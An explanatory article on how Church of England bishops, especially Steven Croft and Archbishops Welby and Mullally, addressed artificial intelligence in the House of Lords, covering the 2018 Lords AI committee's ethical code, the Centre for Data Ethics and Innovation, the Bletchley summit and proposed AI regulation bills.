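# Church of England bishops and Archbishop Welby on artificial intelligence in the House of Lords, 2017–2024

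## Bishops in the House of Lords and Archbishop Welby's record on AI

The House of Lords is the second, unelected chamber of the UK Parliament. It revises bills and debates public questions, but the elected House of Commons has the final say. Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit in the Lords because of their office. Between 2017 and 2024, several of them spoke there about how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect work and human dignity, and whether Britain needed new rules to govern it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, spoke about AI repeatedly. Justin Welby, who was Archbishop of Canterbury throughout those years and the most senior bishop in the House, said very little about it there.

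The 26 bishops are called the Lords Spiritual. They are the Archbishops of Canterbury and York, the Bishops of London, Durham and Winchester, and 21 other bishops of English dioceses, who join in order of seniority, according to the UK Parliament guide to the House. Until 2025, a woman went ahead of a more senior man when a place fell vacant. Bishops give up their seats when they retire, at 70 at the latest. A few return with life peerages and sit as ordinary peers rather than Lords Spiritual. Lord Harries, one of Croft's predecessors at Oxford, has spoken in the House as a life peer.

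A bishop can question ministers, speak in or lead debates, scrutinise bills, vote and sit on committees, like any other member. *Lords Spiritual*, a page on the bishops' own parliamentary website, Church of England in Parliament, says that bishops alone have the duty of reading the prayers that open each day's business. They take turns, a week or two each per year, because they also have dioceses to run. Only a minority are in the chamber on any given day.

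The bishops have no whip, the party manager who tells members how to vote. In UK Parliament's *Archbishop of Canterbury* (2024), an interview with the Lord Speaker, Welby said that bishops often cancel one another out by voting in opposite directions. A bishop who speaks on AI therefore gives a personal view, which need not be the agreed policy of the Church. But the bishops do divide up subjects, and each volunteers for one or two areas of policy, usually ones that fit the bishop's expertise or existing job in the Church. Croft took technology, and in evidence to a parliamentary group in December 2024, which the Diocese of Oxford published, he described himself as trying to lead for the bishops on "technology, AI and online safety". His last speech in the House, in July 2026, was also about AI.

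### Who spoke on AI, 2017 to 2024

Peter Forster, then Bishop of Chester, is first on the list. On 8 February 2017, the Lords debated an amendment that would have let Ofcom, the communications regulator, evaluate algorithms and publish the results. According to Church of England in Parliament, Forster called the amendment important because it touched on AI's effects across the whole of life. He argued from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, that AI would become more common and more potent in the hands of terrorists.

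The main interventions from then until the end of 2024 were these:

| Date | Bishop | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2017 | Chester | Amendment on Ofcom and algorithms |
| 8 December 2017 | Canterbury (Welby) and Oxford (Croft) | Debate on education |
| 5 July 2018 | Oxford | Question on health service data |
| 19 November 2018 | Oxford | Debate on the Lords AI committee's report |
| 25 May 2022 | Oxford | Debate on a follow-up report |
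| 13 November 2023 | Oxford | King's Speech debate |
| 13 February 2024 | York | Question on AI-made intimate images |
| 22 March 2024 | Worcester | Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill |
| April 2024 | Newcastle | Debate on AI in weapon systems |
| 9 May 2024 | St Albans | Written question on language learning |
| 19 July 2024 | Oxford | King's Speech debate |
| Autumn 2024 | St Albans | Written question on "deepfake nude" apps |

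For six years Croft was almost the only bishop to speak about AI in the Lords, but in 2024 four others did too. The Archbishop of York only asked a minister what the non-malicious sharing of a fake intimate image could possibly be. The Bishop of St Albans asked whether AI reduced the need to learn foreign languages, and the education minister, Baroness Barran, replied that AI could help pupils learn a language but should not replace the learning. Both exchanges are on Church of England in Parliament. The Bishops of Worcester and Newcastle made full speeches. Worcester's supported a private member's bill, a type of bill that is introduced by a member who is not a minister and seldom becomes law.

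### Welby in the chamber

By recent custom, the Archbishop of Canterbury leads a debate in the House of Lords each December. Welby chose education as the subject for the debate on 8 December 2017. It was a take-note debate, in which members discuss a subject without making a decision. The text is in Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament, and is republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

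Welby began his opening speech with the events of 1811, when the layman Joshua Watson founded the society behind the Church's schools and the Luddite protests began among workers who feared that machines would make them redundant. He argued that two centuries later new technology was again threatening settled patterns of work. He borrowed the World Economic Forum's account of a "fourth industrial revolution" and read out its list of ten technologies, which starts with AI, robotics, the internet of things and driverless vehicles and ends with quantum computing. That is the only time he names AI in the speech as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2017).

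Welby proposed changes to schools and colleges. He said England had neglected further education since at least 1944, and he attributed this to class. He wanted technical training to have more prestige and people to be able to keep learning throughout their lives. He also thought training would fail without shared values, because skills would become "personal possessions for our own advantage". In his closing speech, reprinted in Church of England in Parliament's *Archbishop leads Lords debate on the role of education* (2017), he told employers who complain that recruits are not "work ready" that training them is the employer's duty. These remarks all concern the people whose jobs new technology might take. Welby said nothing that day about the companies that build AI or what the law should require of them.

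Croft spoke in the same debate and addressed the technology more directly. By then he was a member of the Lords select committee on AI, and his diocese had more than 280 church schools. He predicted that his three grandsons, the eldest aged two and a half, would probably never drive a car, and that between 20% and 40% of current jobs would be gone by the time they left school, which will be in the mid-2030s.

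The government had just promised £84 million to train 8,000 computer science teachers. Croft welcomed the money but wanted ethics at the centre of what those teachers taught. In Church of England in Parliament's *Education debate* (2017), he said a child would need to learn how to set boundaries online, recognise addiction and build human relationships "alongside followers". He asked the minister whether the computer science curriculum would include ethics, whether schools would bring digital questions into their teaching on character and values, and whether the government had considered a Cabinet minister for digital development.

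After that, Welby came closest to discussing AI on 10 December 2021, when he led a debate on freedom of speech. He never named AI, but he complained that "impersonal and market-driven algorithms" decide how much variety people see online, and that bots can turn heckling from an irritation into a threat to social stability. He said technology companies and governments had to do more about misinformation, although regulation alone could not be the answer. He deferred to Croft on the detail and praised his expertise in his closing remarks, according to Church of England in Parliament's *Archbishop leads debate on freedom of speech* (2021).

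Welby's only known mention of AI in the chamber is one item in a list. Parallel Parliament lists his last ten speeches in the Lords, from December 2023 to 5 December 2024. Their subjects are families, the Rwanda asylum bill (twice), Palestinian statehood, foreign affairs, water companies, the King's Speech, Sudan, Ukraine and housing. Church of England in Parliament's *Illegal Migration Bill* (2023) shows that he was busy with migration, banking rules, social care and climate in the spring of 2023. UK Parliament's *The Lord Archbishop of Canterbury*, his entry on the members' register, lists ten policy interests, none of which is technology. He may have mentioned AI elsewhere, since a speech's title would not reveal a passing mention. The bishops' division of labour probably explains much of why the record is so short, since Croft had the AI brief and Welby clearly trusted him with it.

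### The science commission and the Rome Call

Welby did more about AI outside Parliament. Croft told the Lords in May 2022, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022), that the archbishop had led the formation of the new Anglican Communion Science Commission. The Anglican Communion is the worldwide family of churches to which the Church of England belongs. Croft, who became the commission's co-chair, said it aimed to help those churches engage more confidently with science. In November 2024 Croft attended a gathering of lead science bishops from 22 of the Communion's provinces, most of them in the global South. The commission covers science in general, so it counts only in part towards Welby's record on AI.

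The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM were among the early signatories. Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics* lists the six principles that signatories commit to: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Under the Call, AI should also serve humanity ahead of profit and should not gradually replace people at work.

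Welby took the Call to the Church first. In February 2024 the General Synod, the Church of England's governing assembly, debated a motion from Croft's diocese on the dignity of work, and Welby moved an amendment to endorse the Call. He told the Synod that science and technology were "a lion that can and must be tamed". The Church of England (2024) reported that members passed the amended motion overwhelmingly. The vote gave the Call the backing of the Church as a body, which a bishop's speech in the Lords could not have done.

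On 30 April 2024 Welby signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Rome on the Church's behalf. His statement, printed in full by Rome Call (2024), is his longest known statement on AI. He said the advances AI offers "cannot be the sole property of its developers" and must serve the common good, the climate and sustainable development. In his view, how people understand AI depends on how they understand being human.

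It is hard to say what the signature changed. The Call is voluntary, and no court or regulator enforces it. Its principles are also broad enough that companies selling AI and a Church worried about jobs could both sign it. Welby sat in the Lords for seven months after the ceremony, and there is no sign that he argued for the Call there.

### Mullally's debate of June 2026

His successor, Sarah Mullally, made AI the subject of the first debate she led as archbishop. On 5 June 2026 she moved that the House take note of AI's impact "on human relationships and society", and peers spoke for almost five hours. Pope Leo had recently published an encyclical on the same theme, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

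Mullally organised her speech, in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), around three questions: what it means to be human, what gives life purpose, and what truth is. On the first, she drew on her earlier career as a nurse. She said AI was making childbirth safer through better ultrasound and foetal heart monitoring, but that no machine should replace the person at the bedside who has to give bad news. She also cited a Durham University report on chatbots that role-play child abuse and rape, blamed the companies' design choices as well as the users, and called existing regulation "wholly inadequate". On the second, she worried about young people out of work and about heavy users of AI who stop thinking for themselves. On the third, she feared that people surrounded by fakes would end up believing nothing.

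This was a far fuller treatment than anything Welby gave the House, but it was still thin on policy. Mullally asked for technology "at a human pace", and for faith communities and the rest of civil society (organisations outside government and business) to have a say. Her main remedy was moral. She wanted people at every level, including the owners of AI companies, to choose to make some sacrifice to serve others. Peers from the political parties made blunter demands. Lord Knight, for Labour, told ministers to have the "backbone" to regulate even if it put a US trade deal at risk. Lord Waldegrave, a Conservative, wanted regulation because machines might soon design more intelligent machines without human control. In her closing speech, Mullally paid tribute to Croft's years of work on the subject (Church of England in Parliament, *Archbishop of Canterbury leads debate on impact of AI on human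 relationships*, 2026).

### Should bishops have seats at all?

Some people think none of these speeches should have come from a reserved seat. The National Secular Society, which campaigns against religious privilege, objected to Welby's 2017 education debate on the day he held it. In *NSS accuses Welby of 'cynical abuse of religious privilege'* (2017), the society's chief executive, Stephen Evans, accused him of using the Lords to promote the Church's schools at the expense of others. Evans argued that schools without a religious character teach the same values, and that bishops should lose their automatic right to sit. Welby had told the House that it would be "ridiculous" to read his remarks as an attack on such schools.

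Peers debated the bishops' place in the House of Lords in March 2025, when Lord Blencathra proposed cutting their number from 26 to five. Viscount Hailsham called their right to sit "a self-perpetuating oligarchy", and Baroness Berridge objected to one denomination's monopoly. The Bishop of Sheffield, Pete Wilcox, defended the bishops. He said that five could not do the work alongside their dioceses, and that the bishops were not partisan, having sided with the Labour government in only five of the 29 votes they had taken part in since the election. Lord Moore, a Roman Catholic, thought that the bishops made the House more welcoming to other faiths, and Earl Attlee, who does not believe in God, wanted to keep some "religious or moral input". The government was content for them to stay for the time being. Church Times' *Peers reject cutting number of Bishops in the Lords* (2025) reported that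 every amendment had fallen or been withdrawn by its sponsor.

Attlee's argument bears most directly on AI. Croft made a version of it in his December 2024 evidence, saying that churches bring a global view and a realistic sense of human weakness, which he contrasted with the "naïve libertarianism" of some technology companies. Church Times' *Leader comment* (2026) cited Mullally's speech as proof that the Lords Spiritual bring "a valuable perspective", but Church Times is an Anglican newspaper and could be expected to take that view.

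The record on AI is decent evidence that bishops can be useful in the House, but weaker evidence that they need reserved places. Croft learned much of what he knew about AI on a select committee, where most members were not bishops, and the monarch, on the Prime Minister's advice, could give someone like him a life peerage, as happened with Lord Harries. Mullally welcomed Lord Clement-Jones's remark that people of faith and of none share common ground on human dignity. If they do, people other than bishops can make that case too. An archbishop has a good chance, as few other members do, of getting most of a day's debate on a subject of his or her choosing. Mullally used hers for AI, while Welby used his for education in 2017 and free speech in 2021. The National Secular Society objected to this use of the House's time.

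## Steven Croft, the Lords AI committee and the case for an ethical code

On 29 June 2017 the Lords set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of members appointed to take evidence on the technology's economic, ethical and social effects and report back to the House. Its 13 members included Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, who chaired it, and Croft, the only bishop. Croft (2018) reports in *The Only Way Is Ethics* that the committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. Members also visited the AI company DeepMind and attended a training session on neural networks.

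The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence agreed its report, *AI in the UK*, in March 2018 and published it on 16 April. The report makes 74 recommendations. It gives little space to superintelligent machines and concentrates on risks that the committee considered "far more mundane, yet still pressing", such as prejudice in automated decisions and job losses.

Witnesses disagreed about regulation. Professor Chris Reed told the committee that no single set of rules could fit every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, warned that companies would stop calling their products AI to escape the rules. Others wanted the government to act at once. The law firm Bristows argued that strict regulation had helped people trust aviation and could do the same for AI, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch called for a supervisory body. But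 few witnesses could say which specific rules they wanted.

The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sectors. It did not propose a new AI regulator, but it asked the government to look for gaps in existing rules and wanted advice from the National Audit Office on whether the regulators had enough money for the extra work.

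In the meantime, the committee proposed an "AI code", a set of ethical principles that companies and public bodies could sign up to. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body that the government was setting up, would write the code "with a degree of urgency". An outside organisation, possibly the CDEI, would check that signatories followed it and could withdraw its seal of approval if they did not. The code would have no legal force at first, but Parliament could later base a law on it.

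### Ten commandments and five principles

The committee offered five principles as a starting point for the code. Croft had already published a longer list of his own. He presented it at a policy seminar in London on 27 February 2018 (Middleton, 2018, *Top priest shares 'The Ten Commandments of A.I.' for ethical computing*), two weeks before the committee agreed its report. The table sets his ten commandments, which Christian Today printed in full, beside the committee's principles.

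| Croft's commandments, February 2018 | The committee's principles, April 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. Design AI for everyone and for humanity's benefit | 1. Develop AI for the common good and humanity's benefit |
| 2. Transparency, fairness and clear signposting | 2. Intelligibility and fairness |
| 3. Respect for data rights and privacy | 3. Respect for data rights and privacy |
| 4. Use AI to reduce inequality of wealth, health and opportunity | None |
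| 5. No AI for crime, or to subvert democracy, truth or courtesy | Partly in 5, through the word "deceive" |
| 6. AI should mainly augment human labour and creativity, not replace them | None |
| 7. A right to education for life with AI | 4. A right to education for life with AI |
| 8. Never develop AI without considering the ethical consequences | None |
| 9. No autonomous power to hurt or destroy | 5. No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive |
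| 10. Governments should steer AI research towards the most urgent problems | None, though Croft read it into 1 |

The committee kept five of Croft's commandments with small changes. It replaced "transparency" with "intelligibility" because it thought that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, and that most people would find an explanation of a decision more useful. It also included part of the fifth commandment in its last principle. When Croft explained that principle in April, he wrote about guarding "public truth and courtesy", which is close to the wording of his fifth commandment.

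The eighth commandment is partly reflected elsewhere in the report, which says that organisations signing the code should have considered setting up ethical advisory boards. The commandments on inequality and human labour have no equivalent in the code. The committee knew of the idea that AI should augment workers and not replace them, because its report says that IBM and the software company Sage both adopted it in 2017. The report does not explain the omission. It predicts that many jobs will disappear and proposes retraining as the remedy, so members may have thought it odd to endorse a principle that they expected employers to break.

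Croft went further than the committee on economics. In a Church Times article in January 2018, he wrote that AI needed a better vision of the economy than free-market capitalism, and he suggested a universal basic income or universal basic services. The code contains no such proposals. When he explained its first principle to the Lords that November, he raised inequality again, adding that AI should not be for "the profit of the few".

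### Who wrote the principles?

During Mullally's debate in June 2026, Clement-Jones said of Croft, "It was he who proposed the ethical framework of five principles", according to Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI in society*. As the committee's chairman, Clement-Jones was well placed to know, but he was speaking eight years later, in a speech that thanked the Church for its work on AI.

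Croft's own accounts are more modest. On the day the report came out, he wrote that "the Committee shaped five principles" towards the end of its inquiry, after listening to people from industry, universities and regulators. In 2022 he told the Lords that there had originally been ten commandments, which the committee had "wisely whittled down".

The wording of the two lists supports Clement-Jones's account. Both mention the privacy of "individuals, families or communities", give citizens a right to the education they need to flourish "mentally, emotionally and economically", and use the unusual phrase "autonomous power to hurt". Croft may have taken some of this from drafts that the committee was already discussing. In January, Croft (2018), in *Tough questions for technology*, had said that members were just beginning to distil their evidence. Most likely, Croft drafted the ten and his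 colleagues decided which to keep. If so, he wrote most of the words of the code, but the committee decided to leave out inequality and human labour.

### The speech of 19 November 2018

When the Lords debated the report in November 2018, Clement-Jones gave the government "a mixed scorecard" for its response so far (Parallel Parliament (2018)). Croft said that when he started to study AI, he was kept awake at night by conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. "We are probably more than a generation away from those risks," he said (Hansard, reprinted in Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate on impact of artificial intelligence*). As the inquiry went on, he lost sleep over what AI was already doing.

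He gave two examples. Campaigners were using AI to target small groups of voters with advertisements, which he thought was changing political debate and people's sense of what was true. In the Dearne Valley, in his former diocese of Sheffield, warehouses and call centres had replaced the coal mines, and he expected "immense disruption" to those jobs within ten years.

Croft said that his mental picture of AI had changed from "the Terminator robot beloved of headline writers" to a supermarket loyalty card. A loyalty card gives shoppers a small benefit while the shop records their habits, which most shoppers barely notice. For Croft, AI was a virtual version of the card, "silently collecting data" that companies sell and reuse. The image suited the AI that most people met in 2018, but it was a worse guide to the future because it drew attention to what companies know about people and away from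 what AI systems might do by themselves. Croft gave no evidence for his estimate of a generation. He later took the larger dangers more seriously, telling the Lords in July 2023 that humanity was "rightly afraid" of destroying itself with technology.

He presented the code as a modest measure. He said experts from every sector had asked for government and civil society to have a stronger role, "not necessarily to regulate but to benchmark and encourage good practice". In April he had written that most of the first generation of AI developers were very ethical, and that regulation would be needed for the next generation. But in November he asked the government only to affirm the five principles that afternoon and to take "move fast and mend things" as its motto.

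### The test of May 2022

In a debate on 25 May 2022, Croft used the five principles to judge what the government had done. The debate was about *No Room for Complacency*, a follow-up report that the Lords Liaison Committee had published in December 2020. Croft went through the principles in order, and Church of England in Parliament reprints his speech in *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence*.

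On the common good, he said that government, not "big tech", must lead, and that people should share fairly in the wealth AI creates. He said this "simply will not happen without national and international regulation and investment". This was very different from his earlier position, "not necessarily to regulate".

On fairness, he listed sensitive decisions in which algorithms already played a part or soon could: probation, sentencing, loans, exam results and the social care of children. He agreed with the government that each field needed its own approach, but he wanted a strong body to co-ordinate them, and there wasn't one. He was more positive about privacy. He thought people were still careless with their data, but called the Online Safety Bill "a very welcome and major step forward".

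Croft thought the government had done worst on the fourth principle, education. He wanted ministers to spend much more on teaching everyone what AI is, what it can do well and what its risks are. In his view, parents needed help with children growing up online, and workers needed to know their rights. He also called for new laws to promote good work. On the fifth principle, he asked for a United Nations treaty to limit autonomous weapons.

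Lord Parkinson replied for the government that it had helped to fund 2,500 postgraduate conversion courses in AI, many for students without a scientific background, and had since announced 2,000 more scholarships and 1,000 more PhD places (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022). His reply did little to answer Croft's criticism, because these courses train specialists and Croft had asked about everyone else. On wider public understanding, Parkinson said only that two government bodies were sharing good practice on how to communicate clearly about AI.

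Parkinson also promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI governance by the end of the year. It would be "innovation-friendly" and in proportion to the risks. He said ministers were considering whether they needed "a set of cross-cutting principles" on matters such as safety. The committee had proposed such a set four years earlier. Clement-Jones thanked Parkinson for an elegant reply but said peers always wanted "stronger meat".

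### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The committee's plan depended on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had announced it in the 2017 budget as a "world-first advisory body" and given it £9 million. In November 2018, in the same week as the Lords debate, ministers named Croft to its first board, according to the Diocese of Oxford. He served for three years.

The CDEI did some useful work. Edwina Dunn, who joined the board in the same month and later chaired it, claimed that its reviews had shaped the government's thinking on algorithmic bias and online targeting (Dunn (2023), in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*). As departing chair, she was likely to speak well of the CDEI, but Parkinson had also told the Lords that it was helping the Ministry of Defence to write ethical principles for its use of AI. Croft cited the centre's *AI Barometer* in the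 House in September 2020, when he asked ministers about the benefits and risks of using AI against Covid-19 (Church of England in Parliament (2020), *Bishop of Oxford asks about ethics in technology*).

But the CDEI never became independent of the government. Early in 2023 ministers brought it inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its director, Felicity Burch, told the board in March that the move offered opportunities, according to the minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023).

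On 24 July 2023 Croft told the Lords that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) had begun well but "was never established on an independent legal footing" and seemed to have slipped ever further from the centre of the government's thinking. He had hoped that it would oversee what companies were doing and bring the public and civil society into the discussion, and he asked what plans ministers had for it. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the CDEI still led the government's work on trustworthy innovation. Both speeches are in Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on development of advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

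Less than seven weeks later, on 9 September, the government closed the advisory board without a public announcement. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* revealed the closure. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. A former senior official said that staff had at first assumed the centre would leave government or get its own legal powers. By the end, the centre was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The CDEI had also written a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, but a former board member complained that central government had not adopted it widely.

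The government said that the board members' fixed terms had run out and that it would now consult a wider range of experts. Camrose told Croft much the same in a written answer in October (Church of England in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). A wider range of experts might well give better advice on a particular project, but ministers can choose whom to ask and whether to ask at all. The board kept minutes, and its members had come through the public appointments process. Croft was therefore right about independence, and probably also about the centre's influence by 2023, although the centre had achieved more in its early years than his speech suggested.

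The government later renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In January 2025 it broke up the unit and spread its staff across the department. The aim, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), was to put specialists close to the people adopting AI.

### What the code achieved

The government had shown little interest in the code from the beginning. It published its formal reply to the committee, *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), that June. Ministers fully accepted that blanket regulation would be wrong but promised nothing on the code. They explained that they had answered recommendations about the CDEI only in part, or not at all, because they were still setting it up and wanted to consult on its role first.

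Ministers were just as reluctant about two other recommendations. The committee had asked industry to set up a voluntary way of telling consumers when AI makes significant decisions about them. The government said it would raise the matter with a new advisory council, and that for now each business could decide for itself. The committee had also wanted a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. Ministers replied by listing the bodies they were creating and the money they were spending, but did not mention a summit.

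The committee had proposed, as a compromise, a code and someone to check that organisations followed it, with no new law for now. The government agreed not to legislate for now but put off the code and the checks. There is no sign that the CDEI ever issued the code. In February 2020, after more than a year on its board, Croft was still asking for agreed principles by which to judge the public sector's use of AI (Church of England in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for agreed principles* (2020)). According to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, the Liaison Committee decided that December that the argument about ethics was over and that the government should move on from deciding what the ethics are. Parkinson's remark in 2022 suggests that ministers had still not decided whether they wanted principles.

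Clement-Jones said in 2026 that the substance of the code's five principles had found its way into the AI principles of the G20 and the OECD, two international groupings of mostly large or rich economies. The lists may well overlap, but that does not show that one came from another. Companies were publishing similar principles before the committee reported, and both IBM's and Sage's included transparency.

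The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch had told the committee that a voluntary code could not work. He argued that people did not yet agree on what was acceptable, so each company would interpret the principles in its own way, and only law would be effective. The committee heard some evidence for this view when Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia struggled to explain how the company made sure its staff followed its ethical principles. The committee proposed an outside body that could withdraw a company's seal of approval, which might have made the code more than a "box-ticking exercise". The government never gave any organisation that job, so the idea was never tested.

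## The Bletchley summit, the AI bills and the case for binding rules

On 29 March 2023 the Conservative government published the white paper that Lord Parkinson had promised by the end of 2022. It set five principles for the use of AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields. Ministers wanted no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

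Their main reason, given in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), was that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements could hold back innovation and would be hard to change as the technology developed. They also thought the risk came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself. A chatbot is much less dangerous when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, a subject medical regulators already understand.

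Ministers expected eventually to place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, unless the voluntary system worked without one. That duty would not have applied to the companies that build AI, so the bishops disagreed with the government about who should be under an obligation as well as when Parliament should act.

### Questions before the summit

In June 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. On 26 June the Archbishop of York, Stephen Cottrell, told the Lords he was slightly concerned that it would be a gathering of business leaders, and asked whether civil society would be there. Viscount Camrose, the minister, said the government had not yet settled the guest list but that "we will have, if I may use the phrase, a broad church". The exchange is in Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York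 asks about role of civil societies* (2023).

Croft next spoke on the Online Safety Bill, which made online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and content harmful to children, under Ofcom's supervision. The government had tabled amendments to make clear how the bill applied to generative AI, which produces text, images or video. On 6 July Croft welcomed them and asked whether the bill could now cope with another year of change like the last one, and whether Ofcom had enough power to assess future risks. Parkinson replied that the changes "certainly help" but that the subject would need constant scrutiny, according to Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023).

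The bill became law that October, but in May 2026 peers were still discussing what to do about AI chatbots. One speaker in Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026) cited the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, which rose from 13 in 2024 to more than 3,400 in 2025.

Croft made his fullest argument of that summer on 24 July, in a debate on advanced AI. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who belongs to no party, opened it by calling the white paper sensible but partly "overtaken by events". He wanted Parliament to put the paper's five principles into law soon. Croft began with ethics, saying that "risk and regulation must both rest on the foundation of ethics", according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023). He borrowed Pope John Paul II's idea that morals have to develop in proportion to technology but usually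 fall behind. He thought engineers could not close that gap alone, so the whole of society had to discuss whether AI would bring greater equality and dignity or "human enslavement to algorithms".

He then asked how civil society would take part in regulation and in the summit. He also wanted ministers to commit to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. He saw it as a counterweight to "the unrestrained development of technology".

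The bishops' website prints the start of another peer's speech under Camrose's name, so this account of his answer follows the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2023). On ethics, he told Croft that the government's principles were already "values-based". He also said that more than 300 people had attended round tables and workshops on the white paper, including trade unions and civil society groups he had met himself, and that more than 400 organisations and individuals had sent written evidence.

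Those numbers are respectable, but they were about the white paper. Of the summit, Camrose said it would bring together "key countries, as well as leading tech companies and researchers". He did not list civil society, though he had promised a broad church four weeks earlier. Nor did he mention the precautionary principle, which Labour's front bench had just endorsed. He said the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed", which leaves critics to show the need first. Croft did not say how much evidence of danger should be enough to stop a product, so it is hard to know what precaution would have required.

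### Who was in the room at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and promised to work together on them. Leading companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. These promises were not legally binding. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science. Ministers set out these results in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

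On 13 November, Croft congratulated the government during the debate on the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. But he complained that ministers had talked to technology companies and not to the rest of society. He said that the summit was supposed to include civil society, but that he had "seen no evidence of this third key voice in the room". He was referring to trade unions, academia, community groups and faith communities (Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2023)).

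Taken literally, Croft's claim was wrong. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 organisations under "academia and civil society", including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. There were fewer industry bodies: 40, half of them American, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Universities, one of the four groups Croft named, were well represented.

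He was right, or very nearly right, about the other three. The list contains no trade unions, no local community groups and no churches or other faith bodies. Most of the 46 are universities, research institutes and think tanks.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts had made the complaint more accurately in an open letter to Sunak. They called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited" and said that the workers and communities most affected by AI had been marginalised. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, names the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International among the signatories. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, although both were on the guest list. The signatories also objected that the agenda dwelt on remote catastrophes while algorithms were already getting people fired.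 Croft, however, thought the catastrophes were worth discussing.

The government defended itself by saying that places were limited and that it had listened to people beforehand. Its summary of the preparations lists 24 events and hundreds of participants. Its partners for these events were two national academies, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and two business networks, so the preparations had much the same bias as the guest list. About 30 faith leaders held their own meeting, hosted by Google, and some of them wrote to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asking to take part in the discussion. Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that they warned of short-term commercial interests outweighing ethical concerns.

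### From "more than a generation" to "this and future decades"

In the same speech of November 2023, Croft called climate change and AI "areas of existential risk in this and future decades". In 2018 he had thought the gravest dangers of AI were probably more than a generation away. He did not explain the change, but the most likely reason is the progress of generative AI. In July 2023 he had spoken of how far it had come in a single year.

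By the end of 2026 the later view looked much better than the earlier one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government was particularly worried about AI systems that help to create and improve their successors with less and less human involvement. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister that July, told a committee of MPs that the technology was moving so fast that governments might have to start work on safeguards before a summit planned for November 2027. The government's concern does not prove that disaster is close, but ministers were now planning for dangers that Croft, only eight years earlier, had expected his grandchildren's generation to face.

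However, Croft used the word "existential" loosely. In July 2026 he spoke of existential risks to mental health, truth, relationships and patterns of work, most of which would not threaten humanity's survival. It is therefore unclear whether in 2023 he meant human extinction or severe damage to society. His remedy was mild for either danger. He asked ministers for a deeper conversation with civil society, but not for any limit on the most powerful models.

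### Lord Holmes's bill

A Conservative peer made the more concrete proposal. Lord Holmes of Richmond had sat on the Lords AI committee with Croft, and his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill was an attempt to give the white paper's principles legal force. The Lords debated it on 22 March 2024. As Holmes explained it, in Hansard, the bill would:

- create a small AI authority to check whether existing regulators and laws could deal with AI, and to find the gaps;
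- write the principles into law;
- provide for "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products on real customers under supervision;
- require organisations to give someone the role of AI responsible officer;
- require labels on products and services that use AI, and make companies report the third-party material they use;
- require the authority to consult the public;
- allow ministers to create offences and fines.

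John Inge, the Bishop of Worcester, supported it. He derived two rules from Christian principles that he hoped everyone of good will would share. The first was that the more a new tool threatens human dignity and agency, the more carefully government should examine and regulate it. The second was that government has a duty to protect weak and marginalised people, who cannot always help themselves. He did not think a policy of "observe first, intervene later" satisfied either rule.

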